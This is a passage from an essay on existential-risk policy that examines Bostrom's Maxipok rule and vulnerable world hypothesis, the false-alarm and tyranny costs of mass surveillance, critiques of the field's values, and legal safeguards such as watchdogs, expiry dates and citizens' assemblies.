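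If the facts are as Bostrom describes, it is hard to disagree, since a country has no right to destroy the world just because it acts within its own borders. But he stipulates those facts, and a real government would have to rely on its intelligence services to establish them. Suppose one in 100 suspicious programmes is dangerous, and the services identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 programmes, they would accuse about nine that are dangerous and 50 that are not. If the government attacked every programme they accused, about 85 per cent of its attacks would hit a harmless target. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

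Applied strictly, Maxipok makes this worse, because deaths in the attacked country would count only if they changed the chance of existential catastrophe. But the rule also counts the danger that an attack will start a wider war. If a programme carries a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and attacking it carries a 3 per cent risk of setting off a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers, the attack makes an okay outcome less likely. This may often be true of attacks on countries with large nuclear arsenals.

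### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A foreign laboratory is at least a visible target, but Bostrom later considered technologies so easy to use that any individual might destroy a city or start a plague. In 2013 he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far not drawn a black ball, a discovery that lets people do enormous harm cheaply and allows no effective defence. We were lucky that nuclear weapons need rare and expensive materials. If anyone could make one in a kitchen, and only one person in a million wanted to, 8,000 people would try.

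Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* generalises this image into the claim that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no global authority can solve the world's coordination problems, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of economic output for over a decade. Like California's legislators, he chose measurable figures, and humanity could usually recover from a disaster of that size.

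He considers several ways to avoid catastrophe, including slowing some technologies and making destructive people rarer. Neither would help much once somebody had discovered an easy means of mass destruction. That leaves much stronger policing and global government. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Computers check the recordings in real time, and an officer steps in if someone seems to be preparing a weapon.

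Bostrom did not recommend building this system now, and he warned that even preparing for it could help a future tyrant. But he thought survival might require it in some possible worlds. One practical objection is the number of false alarms. If the computers raised one a day for every million people they watched, officers would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people daily. That burden might be tolerable during a real emergency but unbearable if it were permanent.

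A deeper objection comes from Bostrom's own earlier work. In 2002 he thought surveillance was worth promoting vigorously, provided citizens could also watch the agencies watching them. By 2013 he was noting that universal surveillance could make a regime impossible to overthrow. So the same system could prevent one kind of existential catastrophe and cause another. Suppose it cuts the risk of extinction this century from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Under Maxipok, it is worth having only if it adds less than two percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny or stagnation. Nobody knows how to estimate either change in risk well, and the people who would run the system have an obvious reason to understate the risk of tyranny or stagnation.

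### A small group's values

Because these aims are so demanding, it matters who chose them. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) traces the legal movement against existential risk to an Oxford-based academic community that has studied the subject for about two decades. Lawyers in this movement see themselves as speaking for future generations, who cannot vote, sue or protest.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this community has built its own values into the field's basic concepts. Its outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", defines existential risk as the loss of a vast amount of future value, measured by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist standards that most people don't share. In the 2024 version, they add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the risks. They also fear "securitisation", the treatment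 of an issue as an emergency so grave that the normal rules of politics no longer apply.

Hobson (2023) argues in *Existential security* that researchers in the field often treat existential risks as plain facts and security as attainable and good, without asking who gains power when governments pursue it.

One reply is that an argument can be sound even if an unrepresentative group made it. That is true of a claim about how likely a pandemic is, but much less persuasive for a claim about what humanity should become, because no expertise entitles a few philosophers to decide that for everyone. A better reply is that people can fear extinction without sharing the group's values. For example, the cost-benefit case for spending more on safety counts only people already alive. This reply defends a modest safety programme, but not ranking existential risk above everything else, which does depend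 on the disputed values.

Bostrom replies on democratic grounds that most of the world's people would plausibly come to favour reducing existential risk if they deliberated reasonably about it. The evidence partly supports him. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people considered preventing extinction a priority and wanted society to spend much more on it. But they thought it should come first only if the chance of extinction this century were around 30 per cent, and the median American estimate was 5 per cent. Giving people reasons to rank it higher had little effect. Deliberation may therefore lead people to accept the aim without letting it override all others.

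Bliss's point about future generations is the strongest answer to a purely democratic objection. If everyone alive voted to enjoy themselves and leave a ruined planet, the vote would not make it right. But this supports giving future people a voice, and they might want very different things from what the Oxford philosophers imagine. They might care more about inheriting free institutions than about reaching technological maturity.

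Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers study how extinction and global catastrophes might happen, while a wider debate deals separately with the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. They also want a more diverse field and more democratic policymaking. Separating the two tasks would suit a statute well, since legislators could ask scientists how likely a collapse is without asking them whether a world of modest technology would be a tragedy. It works less well for tyranny, because nobody can measure the risk of a terrible society without first deciding which societies are terrible.

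### Safeguards

The narrow definition in the American Act is harmless as long as officials only write reports. It would become dangerous if Congress gave an agency strong powers and told it to minimise existential risk as the Act defines it. If a surveillance programme would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but raise the risk of permanent world tyranny by three, the agency would have to approve it, because the Act's definition does not include tyranny. Under Bostrom's wider definition, the agency should reject the programme because it makes an okay outcome less likely.

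Counting permanent tyranny as a catastrophe is an important safeguard, but it gives no protection against lesser oppression. A regime that imprisoned its critics for 20 years and then fell would still leave an okay outcome, as would a permanent government that made the future slightly worse. Constitutional rights are better suited to such cases because they apply whatever the agency estimates. A court can forbid imprisonment without trial without estimating the effect on the long-term future.

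Someone outside the agency also has to check those estimates. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that a public watchdog should be able to order reviews of dangerous physics experiments before they go ahead, because the existing reviews often relied on researchers with a personal stake in the result. The same reasoning applies to people with a stake in expanding their own powers. In a legal thesis on existential risk, Arvidsson (2023) suggests examining which people and organisations are behind an assessment and whether they relied on flawed or incomplete information. A judge can investigate both without being a physicist. She could ask, for instance, whether the agency had paid the experts who supported it or had ignored those who disagreed.

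Expiry dates deal with powers that were justified at first but no longer are. A June 2026 draft of the AI legislation would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models, but only for three years. The proposal still met fierce objections, which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Congress could have renewed the provision.

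The weak point of an expiry date is renewal. Suppose legislators vote each year on an emergency power they no longer need, and fear leads them to renew it 80 per cent of the time. The chance that it survives for ten years is about 11 per cent, which is much better than if it were permanent. But if they still need the power and renew it 95 per cent of the time, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will let it lapse within the decade. Real legislatures may renew almost automatically. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave American investigators wide access to business records until the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending the power until 2020, with one brief lapse. An expiry date also gives no protection if the power allows its holder to cancel the vote, so it can't make a worldwide panopticon safe.

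Public debate can affect what the government counts as an emergency. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that people who become more worried about existential risk should become less worried about smaller dangers, such as occasional terrorist attacks, so that total fear stays about the same. This might prevent a government from adding one security agency after another. Voters who have just seen an attack on the news would be hard to persuade, and the proposal conflicts with laws like California's, which direct attention to disasters on that scale.

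A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence over several weekends and then vote, could give a more considered answer than a poll. Its members could decide how much surveillance they would accept for a given reduction in risk, and under what conditions it should end. They could not examine all the evidence in public, because publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus would help the people they wanted to stop. But they would not need the recipe to judge whether the police should be able to search homes without a warrant, and how long that power should last.
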